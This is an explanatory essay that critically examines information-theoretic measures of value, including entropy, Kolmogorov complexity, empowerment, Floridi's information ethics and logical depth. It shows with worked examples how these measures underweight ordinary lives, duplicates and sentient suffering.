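# Information-theoretic definitions of value and the beings and societies they undervalue

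## What it means to measure value in information

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how many bits (answers to yes-or-no questions) it takes to describe, transmit or predict something. Some philosophers, computer scientists and technologists have proposed that such a quantity, or a related one such as complexity or novelty, measures how good a thing is. Others developed these quantities for different purposes, such as making robots curious, but their formulas become measures of worth when someone uses them to compare the value of lives.

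Suppose a dairy farmer and a touring musician are equally happy. The farmer milks the same herd at the same hours every day, while the musician rarely sleeps twice in the same town. If we compressed a complete record of each life, the farmer's file would shrink much more than the musician's, because one ordinary day on the farm describes most of the others. If a life is worth as much as its shortest description is long, the farmer's life is worth less than the musician's, because this measure doesn't take their happiness into account.

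To state what might be wrong with that result, one needs three notions from moral philosophy: intrinsic value, moral status and aggregation.

A thing has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake and not for what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the idea by asking why it is good to help people in need. We might answer that it meets their needs, and that this is good perhaps because it pleases them, but eventually we have to say that something is just good. An axiology is a theory of which things are good in this way, and of what is better than what. Hedonists include only pleasure. The philosopher William Frankena drew up a much longer list that includes health, knowledge, love, beauty and freedom, as well as "adventure and novelty". The view that novelty is good in itself is therefore not eccentric, but the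 claim that a single informational quantity could replace the whole list is unusual. G. E. Moore, who wrote on intrinsic value in the early twentieth century, tested such claims by imagining a thing existing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would be good. Moore found hedonism absurd because it ranks a world of pure pleasure above one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty. A world full of information, with nobody in it to read or feel anything, probably does worse on this test than the world of pure pleasure.

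According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. An animal, for example, has some moral status if there is a reason to spare it suffering for its own sake, regardless of the effects on others. For utilitarians, this means its welfare must be included in the total. Many other philosophers think the being is owed protections, such as a very strong presumption against killing it, that a greater total of welfare elsewhere does not ordinarily override. All beings with full moral status, the highest grade, have it equally. *Moral Status* ties the idea to having interests, which means that things can go well or badly for the being. Cars and paintings lack moral status because they have no interests. A painting can have an informational score just as its painter can, so the score alone does not show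 which of them has interests.

An aggregation rule combines many individual scores into one score for the whole. Under the simplest rule, addition, goods worth 10, 20 and 30 make a whole worth 60. Moore denied that addition works in general, because the conscious enjoyment of a beautiful object could be worth far more than the consciousness and the object added together. Amounts of information don't simply add up either, but the whole is usually less than the sum of its parts, because a description of two things needs to state what they have in common only once.

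### The basic measures

The surprisal of an event is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that some model gave to it beforehand. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10. Shannon entropy is the average surprisal of a random source:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss and a fair ten-sided die 3.32 bits per roll. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives two equivalent readings of the number, as an observer's uncertainty before the outcome and as the information the observer gains, on average, by learning it.

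In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon derived the entropy formula from three conditions that any measure of uncertainty should satisfy. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. It should grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. If a choice is split into two successive choices, the total should stay the same, with the later choice weighted by how often it arises. Only the entropy formula meets all three conditions, up to the choice of unit. Shannon added that the theory did not need this proof and that the definitions were really justified by their implications, which for Shannon concerned telegraphs and telephones.

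Mutual information is the number of bits you learn about one variable by knowing another: I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). It is zero when the two are independent, and it is symmetric, so you learn as much about the weather from a thermometer as you learn about the thermometer from the weather. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information between a channel's input and output, over all the ways a sender could choose the inputs. A teletype with 32 symbols has a capacity of five bits per symbol, even when nobody is typing. Because capacity measures what someone could send, it was later used as a measure of control.

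Unlike all of these measures, Kolmogorov complexity doesn't need probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, contrast it with entropy using the example of a source that can send only two messages. The source's entropy is at most 1 bit, even if each message is an enormously complex book, because entropy describes the source regardless of what its messages contain. Kolmogorov complexity describes the individual book. Changing the programming language can shift its value by a constant, and no program can compute it for every object. In practice, people estimate it from the size of the file after compression with a program such as gzip.

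### Three strings of a million digits

Three strings are each a million decimal digits long. The first is all 1s, the second records a million rolls of a fair ten-sided die, and the third is the first million digits of π.

| Measure | All 1s | Random digits | Digits of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, estimated from how often each digit occurs | 0 | about 3.32 million bits | about 3.32 million bits |
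| Surprisal, if the model makes all strings equally likely | 3.32 million bits | 3.32 million bits | 3.32 million bits |
| Surprisal, if the model puts half its probability on π and spreads the rest evenly | 3.32 million bits | 3.32 million bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information between neighbouring digits | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Kolmogorov complexity | very small | about 3.32 million bits | very small |

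π is indistinguishable from noise by its digit frequencies. *Digit Statistics of the First 22.4 Trillion Decimal Digits of Pi* (2016) found that every sequence of up to three digits appears about as often as it would in a random string. Mathematicians call a number normal if this holds for sequences of every length. According to *Can π generate itself?* (2026), whether π is normal was still an open question in August 2026, although 314 trillion digits had been computed by then.

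Kolmogorov complexity puts π at the other end of the scale, with the row of 1s. A short program can print its digits and needs only to be told where to stop, which takes about 20 bits for a million digits. The random string has no such short description, and hardly any string does. By Grünwald and Vitányi's counting argument, fewer than one string in a thousand has a description even ten bits shorter than itself. *Organized Complexity* (2016) notes that Kolmogorov complexity is sometimes called "random complexity" because pure noise scores highest.

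*Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) explains why the two measures differ for π. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify the first N digits, while entropy measures the much larger average amount needed for any N consecutive digits. For example, the first hundred digits of π are easier to produce than digits 1,001 to 1,100. *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013) adds that the digits carry no uncertainty only for someone who already knows they are the digits of π. A program like gzip searches for repeated stretches without using that fact. It finds none worth using in π, so it returns a file about as long as it would for the random string. A theorist who defines value by Kolmogorov complexity but estimates it with gzip would therefore rank π at the top, even though the definition places it at the bottom.

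The two remaining measures, mutual information and channel capacity, are the same for every string. Neighbouring digits have no mutual information in any of them. In the random string and, as far as anyone can tell, in π, each digit is independent of the last, while in the row of 1s each digit is already certain. A line that carries any digit without error has a capacity of 3.32 bits per digit, whichever string it carries.

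No measure in the table ranks π alone at the top. Anyone who thinks π is the most interesting of the three, because it is neither monotonous nor arbitrary, will want a different measure. Logical depth, which counts the computing time a shortest program needs to produce its output, is one attempt at such a measure.

### Three uses of a measure

People do quite different things with these quantities, and an objection that is fatal to one use can be beside the point for another.

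A measure can serve as an account of what is good. More of the measured quantity is then itself more value, and a world with more of it is to that extent better. Anyone who defends such an account has to answer examples like the farmer and the musician directly, because they cannot appeal to a further value that the number only approximates.

A measure can also serve as a stand-in for something else that is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intrinsic value gives the example of a medical test whose results show that a patient is in good health. The results are good news, but they do not cause the health and are not what anyone ultimately cares about. Someone who treats the complexity of brain activity as a sign of consciousness is using complexity as the same kind of stand-in. A stand-in should be judged empirically, by how often it fails to match the thing it stands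 for, and in whom. If some group of conscious people scores low, the test is at fault, and their scores do not imply that they matter less.

A measure can also be a drive, a quantity that an engineer designs an agent to increase, or that evolution may have shaped animals to increase. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) proposed rewarding a learning machine for every bit it saves by finding a better way to compress its past observations. The machine earns nothing for sitting in the dark once it can predict the darkness, or for watching white noise, which it can never learn to compress. Schmidhuber defends the drive on practical grounds, since rewards from outside are often rare and a machine that explores in the meantime should be better at earning them later. Schmidhuber also distinguishes the theory's subject from ordinary pleasure, such as that of a hot bath on a cold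 day, which is "not what we have in mind here".

Likewise, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it senses some steps later. An agent with four actions that each reliably lead to a different sensor reading has an empowerment of 2 bits. They call empowerment a "utility function", which could mislead readers from ethics. In their field, the phrase means a function that a system uses to determine which situations to prefer, and they hypothesize that following this one may help individual animals survive. Neither paper proposes weighing lives by the quantity it defines.

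Researchers who propose a drive are not responsible for everything that later writers make of it. Shannon faced the same problem early on. *TMI*, a biographical account of Shannon's years of fame, quotes from "The Bandwagon", an editorial in which Shannon complained that researchers in many fields were borrowing information theory because it was fashionable. Shannon wrote that its results were "aimed in a very specific direction" and that applying them in other fields would take slow work with hypotheses and experiments, but expected some of those applications to succeed. A similar attitude seems right for value. Someone could show that empowerment or compression progress is good in itself, but that would take an argument that the original papers do not contain.

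### Four ways to underweight

A measure underweights a being, a state of mind or a society when it assigns it less value than its welfare or equal standing warrants. The measures can do this in four ways, and a single measure may combine several of them.

A definition undervalues someone most plainly when it gives them a low score. The farmer scores low under Kolmogorov complexity because the farmer's compressed record is short. Under empowerment, people risk a low score if their actions make little difference to what they later perceive. Klyubin and colleagues state that empowerment is zero for an agent with no control over what it senses, however much it senses. They add that evolution guided by empowerment would tend to remove the eyes of a creature living in total darkness.

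This measure also discounts a life for resembling others. Grünwald and Vitányi set out a theorem that the complexity of two objects together equals the complexity of one plus the complexity of the other given the shortest program for the first, up to a constant. Suppose the farmer has a neighbour who leads almost the same life. Each record compresses to 1,000 pages, and 900 of those pages would serve for both, so together they need 1,100. Whoever is counted second adds only 100 pages, although they would have scored 1,000 on their own and there is a second person to enjoy or suffer the life. An exact duplicate would add almost nothing.

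Scores can also depend on the observer or the code. In the table, the same digits of π went from 3.32 million bits to 1 bit when the model changed. In Schmidhuber's account of beauty, an observer stores a prototype of the human face and encodes each new face by how it differs from the prototype. The faces that need the fewest bits are the most beautiful to that observer. Schmidhuber takes this to explain why many people prefer faces similar to their own. That may well be true as psychology, but if it were used to measure what people are worth, a stranger's value would depend on whom the observer had grown up with.

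The last is that entropy does not measure whether a life goes well or badly. Shannon set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", and Weaver observed in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* that a message heavy with meaning and pure nonsense can be equal in information under Shannon's theory. The entropy formula contains only probabilities, so it leaves out good and bad as well as meaning. If each of a patient's days is independently comfortable with probability 0.9 and agonising with probability 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits per day. It is the same if the probabilities are swapped, so that nine days in ten are agony. Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the days are agony, so anyone trying to maximise it would have a reason to give the first patient more days of agony.

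### The standard of comparison

Calling these results underweighting assumes that welfare and equal standing are the right standards, and a defender of an informational measure may reject both. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in and whether it is the only thing that matters. Equal standing is also contested. Most people hold that all human adults have the same moral status, and they usually defend this by appealing to a threshold, so that everyone who has a certain capacity, such as the capacity to value things, has full status, however well or badly they exercise it. Richard Arneson asks why, if the capacity matters so much, having more of it does not matter too. Critics also object that any cut-off is arbitrary, since a being just below it hardly differs from one just above. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues in reply that crossing a threshold brings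 a moderate change in status, not a radical one, which weakens the objection by shrinking the difference in status between beings on either side. The alternative is a sliding scale, but if the scale were intelligence, cleverer people would have a stronger right not to be killed.

A defender could therefore accept the verdict on the farmer and say that lives really do differ in worth. That position is consistent, and its conflict with equality does not refute it. But it helps with some of the four problems more than others. Low scores for some individuals are to be expected on any sliding scale. Dependence on the observer is harder to accept even on such a scale, because a being's place on it is supposed to rest on something about that being. And anyone who believes that agony is worse than comfort can object to the measure that cannot distinguish nine days of one from nine days of the other,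 without a theory of equality and with hardly any theory of welfare.

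## The view that everything which exists has worth as information

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave information a moral role two years after Shannon's paper. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he described a living thing as a pattern that persists while its matter comes and goes. It holds off entropy for a while by taking in information and acting on it. Wiener meant entropy in the physicist's sense, the tendency of things to run down into disorder, and he treated it as the evil that people have to resist. In his view, people flourish when they can use their full capacity to learn and adapt, and a society that assigned everyone a single function for life, as an ant colony does, would waste most of that capacity.

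Wiener thought information was good for the beings who process it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi went further and argued that everything that exists has some worth of its own as information, including things that process no information and that nobody uses.

### Information objects, the infosphere and entropy

Floridi wanted a foundation for computer ethics, which in the 1990s consisted mostly of case studies about hacking, privacy and software theft. In *Information ethics*, Floridi (1999) proposed that being, understood as information, is "more elementary and fundamental than life and pain", and that morality should start from being.

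The basic unit of the theory is the information object, a term from object-oriented programming, which packages an item's data with the rules for its behaviour. Floridi, in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, explains it with a chess pawn. The pawn's data are its colour and position, and its rules cover how it moves, captures and turns into a queen. If you lose the wooden piece, you can use a cork instead. We can also describe a person, a spider or a statue as a bundle of properties with certain ways of reacting, although Floridi does not claim that people are only that. Anything logically possible is an information object, including dead ancestors and future generations. The infosphere is all of these objects, with their processes and relations.

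This sense of information has little to do with bits, and the theory contains no formula for how much information an object is. Floridi also uses "entropy" in a metaphysical sense, not a physical or statistical one, to mean the destruction, pollution or impoverishment of information objects. If we shuffled all the letters of a novel, its information in Shannon's sense would increase, because we would need more bits to transmit it, but we would cause entropy in Floridi's sense, because we would ruin the book.

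Floridi's four principles, numbered from zero, are:

0. Nobody ought to cause entropy in the infosphere.
1. People ought to prevent entropy in it.
2. People ought to remove entropy from it.
3. People ought to promote the welfare of information by extending, improving and enriching the infosphere.

The principles are listed in order of increasing moral value. Someone who violates principle 0 deserves more blame than someone who only fails to follow principle 3. An action deserves unqualified praise only if it satisfies principle 0 and at least one other principle. Because most good actions cause some entropy, Floridi also allows that an action is good on balance if it adds more information than entropy.

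### The argument from Mary

A level of abstraction is a choice of which features to observe. We can describe a woman called Mary as this particular individual, as a human being, as an animal, as a living organism or as a physical body. Each description leaves out more features than the last and so applies to more things. "Information object" is the most abstract description, and it applies to everything. Floridi's argument moves up these levels and looks for the point at which moral worth runs out:

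1. Kant held that only free and rational beings have intrinsic worth, because only they can be a source of moral goodness.
2. Suppose that Mary is born irreversibly brain-dead. She will never be free or rational, yet most people think it would be wrong to help ourselves to her organs.
3. A Kantian might reply that Mary would have been free if things had gone normally. Floridi answers that this shows only that she would then have deserved respect, and not that she deserves it now.
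4. Her worth must therefore rest on something she still has and shares with a wider class of things, such as being a living organism.
5. Once she is no longer alive, her corpse still deserves some respect, so life cannot be the lowest threshold either.
6. People also respect rock faces, ancient statues and works of art for their own sake. What all these things have in common is that they are information objects, and any narrower boundary would be arbitrary. Everything that exists therefore has some intrinsic worth.

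This worth is minimal, and other moral considerations can override it. Floridi says to respect information objects for their own sake "if you can".

To support the last step, Floridi rewrites an argument by the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor. Taylor had said that a thing has intrinsic value only if someone can benefit or harm it, and that we can benefit or harm a tree but not a stone. Floridi treats benefit and harm as special cases of enhancement and damage, and anyone can damage a stone or a database. But harm is bad for the one who suffers it, whereas damage to a stone need not be bad for anyone, including the stone. Floridi's version therefore gives up the connection Taylor made between moral status and having interests.

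### What a narrower boundary misses

The theory's greatest strength is the range of beings and things it includes. People once extended moral concern only to fellow citizens. They later extended it to slaves, women, foreigners and animals, and some environmental philosophers now include rivers and whole landscapes. At each stage many people found the next extension absurd. Floridi (2008), replying to critics in *Information Ethics*, draws on this history to argue that we should treat a thing as having worth until someone shows that it has none. Wrongly respecting something, he argues, is a safer mistake than wrongly despising it. That seems right when the respect requires no sacrifice, but it is less clear when respecting one thing means neglecting another.

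Floridi also offers cases that are awkward for theories centred on persons or welfare. In one, a boy playing alone in a dump that nobody visits greatly enjoys throwing stones at the windscreens of abandoned cars. A utilitarian seems bound to say that he is making the world slightly better. Most of us would call it vandalism, and Floridi explains that the boy is destroying things pointlessly. Another case comes from the *Iliad*, where Achilles drags Hector's corpse behind a chariot. Hector can no longer feel it, but Apollo still objects to the outrage done to "senseless clay". In a case closer to computer ethics, a husband secretly reads his wife's diary and finds only fond memories of their marriage. Nothing bad comes of it, but Floridi argues that he has still wronged her, because her private information is part of her.

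A last test of the theory compares two worlds that are exactly alike, except that in one of them somebody has destroyed a unique database. Floridi holds that the world with the database is very slightly better, simply because more exists in it. This is Moore's isolation test again. I suspect many readers will find Floridi's answer appealing only while they imagine that someone might one day open the database.

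### Whether the argument reaches its conclusion

In 2004 the philosopher Kenneth Himma, in *There's something about Mary*, accepted that Mary's corpse deserves respect but denied that everything which exists therefore has worth as information. A Kantian can say that we owe respect to the remains of anyone who once had the relevant capacities, or would normally have developed them. A religious believer can say that Mary's soul survives or that God made her body. Being an information object also doesn't explain why people treat a stillborn child with more reverence than a miscarried fetus, and either with far more than a rock, since all three are information objects to the same extent.

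In Floridi's theory, the answer to the last point is that a thing can have further worth at more detailed levels of abstraction. Himma anticipated this answer and replied that if Mary's humanity explains the extra respect, people who think rocks have no worth at all can give the same explanation.

Himma also observed that we can either accept that both the corpse and everything else have a claim on us, or reject both claims. Some people who are told that respecting a corpse commits them to respecting garbage, nuclear weapons and merely possible people will conclude that their duty was to the grieving family all along. Himma would also reject both claims if forced to choose. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the argument, because Floridi needs the intuition about Mary to be firmer than the intuition about garbage, and for many people it isn't.

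A more technical objection concerns what an information object is. Himma reads it as a set of propositions that describe a thing. Such a set is abstract, like a number, so nobody can destroy it. If a library burns down, the propositions that describe it still exist, and Floridi's principles become impossible to violate. In 2008 replies to other critics, Floridi says that information objects are structures in reality and not descriptions of it, which makes the principles possible to violate again. But this also brings the theory close to the claim that things matter because they physically exist. Himma found that claim more plausible than Floridi's, and it doesn't need the concept of information.

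### Respect without intrinsic value

Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, agrees with Floridi that moral concern should extend beyond human beings and perhaps to some inanimate things. But Brey does not accept that it should extend to all of them, or that whatever deserves respect has intrinsic value. We respect a neighbour's tools because the neighbour needs them, and a flag because of what it stands for. Brey therefore proposes to rebuild Floridi's theory on respect. Objects would deserve respect for their symbolic, practical or emotional value to people or animals, and some objects might deserve none.

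Floridi replies that Brey's proposal would return ethics to a human-centred outlook that ethicists have spent decades trying to leave. This objection is only partly fair, because Brey explicitly includes value for animals. Under his proposal, a dog can still matter for its own sake, unlike an archive, which matters because of its possible readers.

Brey's other objection is that information ethics makes everything equal, so that a human being and a vat of toxic waste have the same worth as information objects. Floridi replies that everything can have some worth without having the same worth, just as all physical things take up space without being the same size. This answers the charge of equality, but we can compare sizes with a ruler, and Floridi still has to explain how to compare worth.

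Capurro (2008), in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, objects to treating value as a basic property of things. He argues that value arises in relations between those who value and what they deal with. Diamonds, for example, are worth nothing in themselves. Human beings have no such value either, but this is because they are the source of valuing, so nobody can put a price on them. Floridi asks whether you would have no value if nobody valued you. Capurro replies that to ask this is to treat a person as one more thing to be valued, and so to overlook Kant's distinction between price and dignity.

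Capurro's position can answer Floridi's question for humans, but it has more difficulty with animals. Capurro thinks that, as far as we know, only humans can reflect on the world in the way that makes them invaluable, whereas Floridi points out that animals evaluate food, partners and enemies all the time. A dog that is not an evaluator in Capurro's sense, and that nobody values, would have little claim to worth.

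Capurro also objects that the four principles would forbid us to delete spam or computer viruses, and would even require us to prevent our own deaths. Floridi replies that Capurro has confused metaphysical entropy with Shannon entropy. This deals with complaints about wasted energy but not with the objection about viruses, because a virus is also an information object in Floridi's sense. To justify deleting it, Floridi has to appeal to the damage it does to other objects.

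### Suffering as the boundary

Doyle (2010), in *A critique of information ethics*, argues that Floridi has not shown why the moral community should extend beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences. Floridi's most direct challenge to that boundary is a thought experiment about "peculiar cows" in his 1999 paper. Genetic engineers have produced living cattle that feel nothing, and people carve meat from them as needed without killing them. Floridi expects us to find this repugnant, and his explanation is that the body's integrity deserves respect even if the cow cannot feel the knife.

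Many people would probably be repelled by the practice. But if it replaced the slaughter of cattle that can feel, anyone who draws the boundary at suffering would have a strong reason to welcome it. If we gave the integrity of the bodies that cannot feel enough weight to forbid the practice, cattle that can suffer would still be slaughtered. Floridi can avoid this result by letting the cattle's suffering override the minimal worth of the bodies, but then suffering decides the case, as Doyle's boundary would suggest.

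### An archive and a dog in pain

A storm cuts the power to a building that houses a veterinary clinic and an archive, and the emergency generator can run either the clinic's pump or the archive's freezer, but not both. The pump gives pain relief to a dog after surgery. Without it, the dog will spend the night in agony but still recover fully. The freezer preserves the only copy of the archive, which nobody has read for decades and nobody will ever read. If the freezer stays off, the archive will be gone by morning.

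Saving the archive clearly satisfies principle 1. Relieving the dog presumably does too, since Floridi counts torture among the gravest ways of causing entropy. We might compare the two using Floridi's list of 27 properties that make the infosphere possible or help it flourish. The list includes accuracy, order, persistence, safety and accessibility, but neither pleasure nor the absence of pain. By these properties, the archive stands to lose nearly everything and the dog rather little, since it will be intact by the end of the week. Some of the properties also conflict, such as confidentiality and dissemination, and Floridi gives no rate at which to trade one for the other.

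Floridi also ranks entities by their capacity to improve the infosphere. Responsible agents, which for Floridi include human beings, gods and fully intelligent robots, rank highest because they can understand the infosphere and improve it deliberately. He gives a dog and a river as examples of things that are not responsible agents. On this scale, the dog's pain gives it no advantage over the archive, which might even rank higher if historians used it. A person with a severe and permanent cognitive disability would also rank low. Floridi could not easily appeal to what that person might have been, because he rejects the same reply in Mary's case.

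In practice Floridi would almost certainly save the dog from its night of agony. The archive's worth can be overridden, and at the level of abstraction where we see the dog as an animal that feels, we have an excellent reason to override it. This is the right answer, but it depends on the dog's sentience. One could try to rank things by how organised they are, as defenders of logical depth do, or by adding welfare as a separate term, but Floridi's theory includes neither.

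It also matters whether minimal worth adds up. Suppose relieving the dog is worth 1,000 units and an object's bare existence is worth a thousandth of a unit. If we can add these worths, more than a million objects outweigh relieving the dog, and a handful of sand might contain that many. Assigning less worth to each object only raises the number needed. If instead no number of objects could outweigh relieving the dog, bare existence matters only when the options are otherwise equal in worth.

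Floridi's writings support both readings. The rule that an action is good if it adds more information than entropy suggests addition, although Floridi doubts that calculation can solve moral problems. Elsewhere Floridi says that the informational level gives guidance when every other level is irrelevant, which sounds like a tie-breaker. A tie-breaker would not harm the dog, but it would seldom affect what anyone should do, and Doyle already complains that the theory's practical implications are mostly unclear. Floridi answers the charge of irrelevance by arguing that moral theories often complement each other, and that this one applies to the design of digital environments, where older theories have struggled.

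Information ethics excludes nobody, and a defender can fairly say that giving a stone a little worth takes none away from the dog. But it underweights sentient beings by removing their special position. If moral status begins with the capacity to suffer, the dog has the only claim in the building, unless a person needs the generator too. If it begins with existence, every file on the shelves also has a claim, and although the dog's is stronger, the theory has no scale for measuring by how much.

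The problem is most serious when continuing to exist means continuing to suffer. Suppose the dog has an incurable disease and is in constant agony, and a vet could painlessly end its life. Killing the dog would destroy an information object, so the principle against causing entropy counts against doing so. A defender could answer that the agony already impoverishes the dog's existence, but that assumes pain is bad for the dog, which does not follow from the definition of an information object.

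## The view that organised complexity is what has value

A scale for comparing the dog with the archive would have to measure something they both have. One candidate is organised complexity, which living things, novels and cities have and which noise and endless repetition lack. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett measures it by logical depth, roughly the amount of computation needed to produce an object from a concise description. He was working on the physics question of what increases when matter organises itself into living things. In their 2019 book chapter *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye argue that logical depth also measures intrinsic value.

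### Logical depth

In its simplest form, the logical depth of an object is the time its shortest program takes to produce it. Of the three strings of a million digits, the random string and the row of 1s are both shallow, although they have very different Kolmogorov complexities. The shortest program for the random string is little more than an instruction to print followed by the digits themselves, while the row of 1s needs only a short loop, and both programs finish quickly. The program for π is also short, but it has to do a lot of arithmetic. Vidal and Delahaye count the first million digits of π as deep. Bennett says only that the second million may be deep, because nobody has ruled out a short program that produces them quickly.

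The simple definition is unstable. Suppose an object's shortest program runs for a thousand years, while a program three bits longer produces the same object in a second. The object counts as very deep, even though a program almost as short produces it quickly. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) lists Bennett's successive attempts at a better definition. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls an object *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time *d* could be shortened by at least *s* bits. This definition treats programs as explanations of how the object arose. Each bit that a program could have saved counts as an ad hoc assumption, and an explanation with many of them is not believable. For example, a program that lists a million digits of π is fast, but about three million bits longer than it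 needs to be.

Antunes, Souto and Vitányi prove in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) that for some sequences of strings, changing *s* by a single bit changes the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function. People and symphonies may not behave like those strings, but anyone who ranks lives by depth still has to choose a value for *s* and defend it. Vidal and Delahaye use the simple definition, "at least in a first approximation", which doesn't require choosing *s* but is still unstable.

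No program can compute the depth of every object, so researchers have to estimate it. *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* (2010) estimates it from the time a computer takes to decompress a compressed file. This would not work for the digits of π, because a program like gzip handles them like random digits and would decompress them just as fast.

An old object can be shallow. A rock may contain evidence that it solidified a billion years ago, but it is shallow if a computer could simulate those years quickly. Bennett explains that its history was long but uneventful. Depth also takes time to build up. By what Bennett calls the slow growth law, a fast process has only a low probability of turning shallow objects into deep ones. For example, a flask of sterile nutrient will not suddenly produce bacteria. If someone adds a single bacterium, its descendants soon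 fill the flask, but most of the increase in depth comes with the first bacterium, because copying a deep object hardly makes the whole any deeper.

### Three imperatives for any intelligent being

Vidal and Delahaye think that most ethical systems are too human-centred. They point out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could not tell us whether it would be wrong to annihilate a newly found planet full of living things. They want a standard that any agent capable of valuing things could adopt, whether it is a person, an organisation, a robot or an extraterrestrial. The standard should also explain values that human societies already share, such as the condemnation of murder, and it should apply to symphonies and scientific theories as well as to people. Logical depth appeals to them because its definition is purely mathematical and does not refer to humans or any other minds.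 They derive three imperatives from it:

1. Preserve organised complexity. This covers protecting endangered species, looking after old buildings and backing up data.
2. Augment it, for example by proving a theorem or composing a piece of music.
3. Recursively promote whatever preserves and augments it. A composer who records a piece makes it less likely that the music will disappear. Someone who founds a library protects many such recordings, and someone who helps a government collect taxes for libraries supports the founders.

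The best argument for the theory is that it explains why some losses seem so bad. The slow growth law implies that nobody can quickly replace a rainforest or a language, which gives us a reason to protect them even if we have no use for them. The third imperative explains why we should value things that are not very complex themselves, such as a library's security system or a stable climate.

The argument for universality is weaker. Any intelligent being could perhaps understand logical depth, but that gives it no reason to value depth, just as knowing how to count an object's atoms gives it no reason to care how many there are. Vidal and Delahaye chose depth mainly because it recovers many values that people already hold. This is evidence about people, and it is hard to see why it should persuade a being with different values.

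Vidal and Delahaye also say that their theory accounts for the value of happiness without making it fundamental. Pleasure and pain evolved because they helped organisms survive, and happy people tend to build up their abilities and relationships. This gives the wrong result for the dog and the archive. The archive is unique and possibly very deep, whereas a night of agony would destroy almost none of the dog's structure and might even add a memory. Vidal and Delahaye do count it as bad when something hurts a person by making them less effective, and they could say the same of a dog, but one night of reduced effectiveness in a dog would count for little against an entire archive.

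### Pull-tabs and dead bodies

Bennett's own examples raise further problems for the theory. During the talk on which *Complexity in the Universe* is based, Bennett showed the audience a pull-tab from a beer can that had been lying outside the hotel. Bennett said the tab was trivial and worthless, but so implausible except as a by-product of biological evolution that it had probably made the ground around it nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer. When an audience member asked how the tab compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, Bennett answered that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much".

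This is sensible if depth measures evidence of a long history, because a small fossil can be evidence of as much evolution as a large one. But using depth to measure value implies that the pull-tab is worth nearly as much as the palace. A defender can reply that the tab adds almost nothing to a world that already contains the civilisation. That reply works only if we measure the depth of the whole world at once, because the tab keeps its high score if we score each object separately.

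Bennett also counts dead bodies as complex. Asked about a colony of bacteria that had died, he said that it was probably still "pretty deep" immediately afterwards and would become shallow as it decayed. The same should be true of people, so killing someone destroys little depth at first, and embalming could preserve much of what remains. Vidal and Delahaye hold that killing a human being is bad, and they could defend this with the second and third imperatives, since a living person can go on to learn and make things. But then how bad a killing is depends on how much the victim would have added, so the theory gives the least protection to people who would add very little, such as someone with advanced dementia.

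The later *Complex-Information Ethics Theory* (Solis, 2022) avoids the problem with the pull-tab by giving intrinsic value to complex systems, while artefacts can have instrumental value to agents. Solis also asks us to perpetuate only what is "net positive", because some complex systems do not deserve to be preserved, but judges them by their effect on "the broader complexity landscape". A disease that only caused pain might therefore pass this test, although one that wiped out other organisms would fail it.

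### Five rules for combining depths

To compare whole worlds, the theory needs an aggregation rule. Vidal and Delahaye divide the world into components C₁ to Cₙ, which might be people, countries or galaxies, and write LD for logical depth. They describe five goals:

- **Global:** maximise LD(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ), the depth of everything taken together.
- **Additive:** maximise LD(C₁) + LD(C₂) + … + LD(Cₙ), the sum of the separate depths.
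- **Egalitarian:** maximise the depth of the least deep component.
- **Elitist:** maximise the depth of the deepest component.
- **Nashian:** maximise the product LD(C₁) × LD(C₂) × … × LD(Cₙ).

They do not choose between these rules, saying that each has arguments in its favour and that someone who wanted to maximise happiness would face the same choice. The comparison with happiness is mostly right, but the global rule behaves differently for depth. Two equally happy twins have twice as much happiness as one, whereas two identical objects together are only about as deep as one.

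Suppose three people have depths of 10, 10 and 3, and the first two are exact duplicates. A policy would destroy one of the duplicates and use the resources to raise the third person's depth from 3 to 5. Assume the depths of unlike people add up, and the duplicates together have a depth of 10.

| Rule | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 10 + 3 = 13 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Better |
| Additive | 10 + 10 + 3 = 23 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Worse |
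| Egalitarian, leaving out the destroyed twin | 3 | 5 | Better |
| Egalitarian, counting the destroyed twin as 0 | 3 | 0 | Worse |
| Elitist | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| Nashian, leaving out the destroyed twin | 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 | 10 × 5 = 50 | Worse |

The global rule favours killing a person to modestly improve someone else, because the victim has a duplicate. Vidal and Delahaye accept something similar for data, writing that erasing a few copies is not so bad if there are many. They also welcome the consequence that a member of an endangered species deserves more care than a member of a species with millions of members.

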